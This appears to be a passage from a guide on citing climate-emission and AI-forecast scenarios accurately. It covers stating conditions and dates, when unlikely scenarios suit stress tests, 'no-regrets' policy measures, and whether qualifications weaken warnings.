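| Date and revisions | Design published April 2026, final emissions September 2026 | Published April 2025, note on the date added November 2025, forecasts revised several times since | Published July 2026 |
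| Suitable purpose | Measuring what new climate policy would add | Discussing how automated AI research could unfold | Debating an international slowdown |

If the authors gave no probability, the writer citing the scenario should say so, because readers otherwise tend to supply their own. A writer who adds a probability from another source should credit that source, not the scenario's authors. One sentence can usually state the kind of scenario, its condition and its date. The reason for citing a scenario is usually clear from the argument, but a writer who cites an improbable one should explain the choice.

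### Two sentences rewritten

Take the sentence "Sea level will rise by X under business as usual", and suppose that X comes from a study that used SSP5-8.5. The writer first has to replace the label with the pathway's name and condition, and "will" with "would". The next step is to find the same study's result for a pathway closer to current policy. In the older set, SSP2-4.5 is a reasonable choice, since the IPCC found it roughly in line with projections based on governments' stated policies. With Y for that result, the sentence becomes:

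> By 2100, sea level would rise by Y under SSP2-4.5, which is roughly in line with governments' stated policies. It would rise by X under SSP5-8.5, which assumes no climate policy and has emissions that researchers in 2026 judged implausible.

Both numbers have to come from the same study. Otherwise the difference between them may come from using different ice-sheet models instead of different emission pathways. If the study has no result for a scenario near current policy, the writer should say so and not scale X down in proportion to temperature, because ice sheets respond slowly and unevenly. Once modellers have run the CMIP7 scenarios and sea-level researchers have used the results, the Medium and High scenarios will be better choices.

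The sentence "Experts predict superhuman AI in 2027" needs more work. "Experts" hides a small group, "superhuman AI" could mean any of several milestones, and "predict" suggests that the group expected it by then. A version that reports the authors' claim is:

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published a scenario set in 2027. Its authors considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year for AGI, but they thought AGI was more likely to arrive after that year. The two lead forecasters' median years were 2028 and 2031.

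A writer in December 2026 should add the revision: "In November 2026, the group's forecasters put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, assuming nobody deliberately slows development." The careless sentence is therefore closer to the group's views now than when the scenario came out. It is still wrong, because it leaves out the condition and presents roughly even odds as a prediction.

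A newspaper with less space could print "AI 2027's authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI but thought it would probably come later". That is only twelve words longer than "Experts predict superhuman AI in 2027" and would have prevented most of the confusion about a delay.

### When to cite an unlikely scenario

| Purpose | What to cite |
|---|---|
| Test whether a dam, bank or emergency plan survives severe conditions | The plausible future that is hardest on it, even if unlikely |
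| Estimate expected costs | Several scenarios, weighted by probability |
| Estimate the benefit of a new policy | The same model with and without that policy, starting from current policies |
| Work out how to reach a goal | A goal-directed scenario |

Stress testing is the clearest reason to use an unlikely scenario. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that infrastructure able to withstand RCP8.5 would probably cope with milder futures, and that engineers can learn what to strengthen from a failure under RCP8.5. It adds that global models divide the Earth into coarse squares and can miss local extremes, so a high-emission run may show what could happen in one town even under lower emissions.

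This reasoning holds for dangers that grow with warming, but some dangers are greatest in other scenarios. A bank that lends to coal mines faces its most severe test under Net Zero 2050, where warming is low and its borrowers lose their customers. If its supervisor tested it only against high emissions, the bank could pass the test and still fail when governments tightened climate policy.

A stress test also doesn't need implausible emissions to include severe warming. NGFS has a version of its Current Policies scenario in which the climate reacts more strongly to emissions than the best estimate suggests. The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* notes that warming under the new High scenario could still exceed 4°C by 2100. According to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*, High reaches the old high scenario's 2100 temperature around 2150. An engineer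 designing a sea wall to last until 2150 can therefore plan for such temperatures using emissions that the scenario's developers consider plausible.

An unlikely scenario is the wrong baseline for estimating a policy's benefits. Suppose climate damage in 2100 would be $9 trillion a year under a very high-emission pathway, $5 trillion under current policies, and $4 trillion if governments also adopted a new carbon tax. The tax would prevent $1 trillion of damage a year. An analyst who used the very high pathway as the baseline would report $5 trillion, crediting the tax with the effects of existing laws and cheap renewables. If the tax cost $2 trillion a year, the analyst would wrongly conclude that its benefits exceeded its cost.

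The same distinction applies to AI. A government can use AI 2027 to test whether it could respond if AI research sped up within months, without believing that this will happen in 2027. To forecast tax revenue for 2028, it also has to consider futures in which AI changes the economy slowly, and how probable each future is.

### Measures that work in many futures

Some decisions do not depend much on which scenario is right. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research met at the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that they disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive but largely agreed on "no-regrets" actions, which would be useful even without a confident forecast. The options the federation drew from the discussion include government capacity to test AI systems independently,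 plans for accidents and misuse, and channels for AI companies to report incidents.

Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations tried a similar approach in Washington in July 2026. They mapped two very different futures for AI and the economy, then worked backwards to the actions worth taking in 2026 in either case.

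"No regrets" is a strong claim, since every measure costs money or attention. In these invented examples, the figures are in millions of dollars:

| Measure | Cost | Value if AI progress is slow | Value if it is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government team that tests AI systems | 50 | 80 | 900 |
| Retraining office workers before they lose their jobs | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

The testing team is worth its cost in both futures, so a government can set it up without settling the argument about timelines. The retraining programme is worth its cost only if the chance of fast progress is above 20% (1,000 / 5,000). If supporters call both measures "no regrets", they hide the forecast that the retraining programme depends on. Even for the testing team, the label applies only to the futures in the table. The government could still regret the $50 million in a third future where the team achieves nothing.

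### Whether qualifications weaken a warning

There is good reason to keep the condition short and put it in the main sentence, because a date or a single alarming number is easier to remember, and the evidence on disclaimers suggests that many readers would forget the qualification. Campaigners may object that nobody acts on a sentence full of conditions, but that is a weaker reason to leave the condition out, because the qualified claims are alarming enough. Few people would board a plane with a 35% chance of crashing, and warming of 2.9°C under current policies would be very harmful.

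An unqualified warning can also make people trust its authors less when events turn out differently. Sriram Krishnan's reported anger over AI 2027 is an example, although its authors had never been confident about the year. A policymaker who feels misled about one date may pay less attention to the next forecast, even if it is better supported.

The Center for Progressive Reform raises a more serious objection. It says that conservatives almost immediately used the 2020 article by Hausfather and Peters to claim that climate scientists were deceiving the public, and that Trump's 2025 executive order repeated the attack. Public corrections do give opponents something to quote, but so do years of papers that called RCP8.5 business as usual. The correction would have been less useful to opponents if fewer papers had used that label.

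Careful labels do not stop a determined opponent, as the proposal to amend the 2023 US assessment showed. But with those labels in place, Kopp could answer by pointing to the assessment's wording, which nobody could have done for the 2018 edition.
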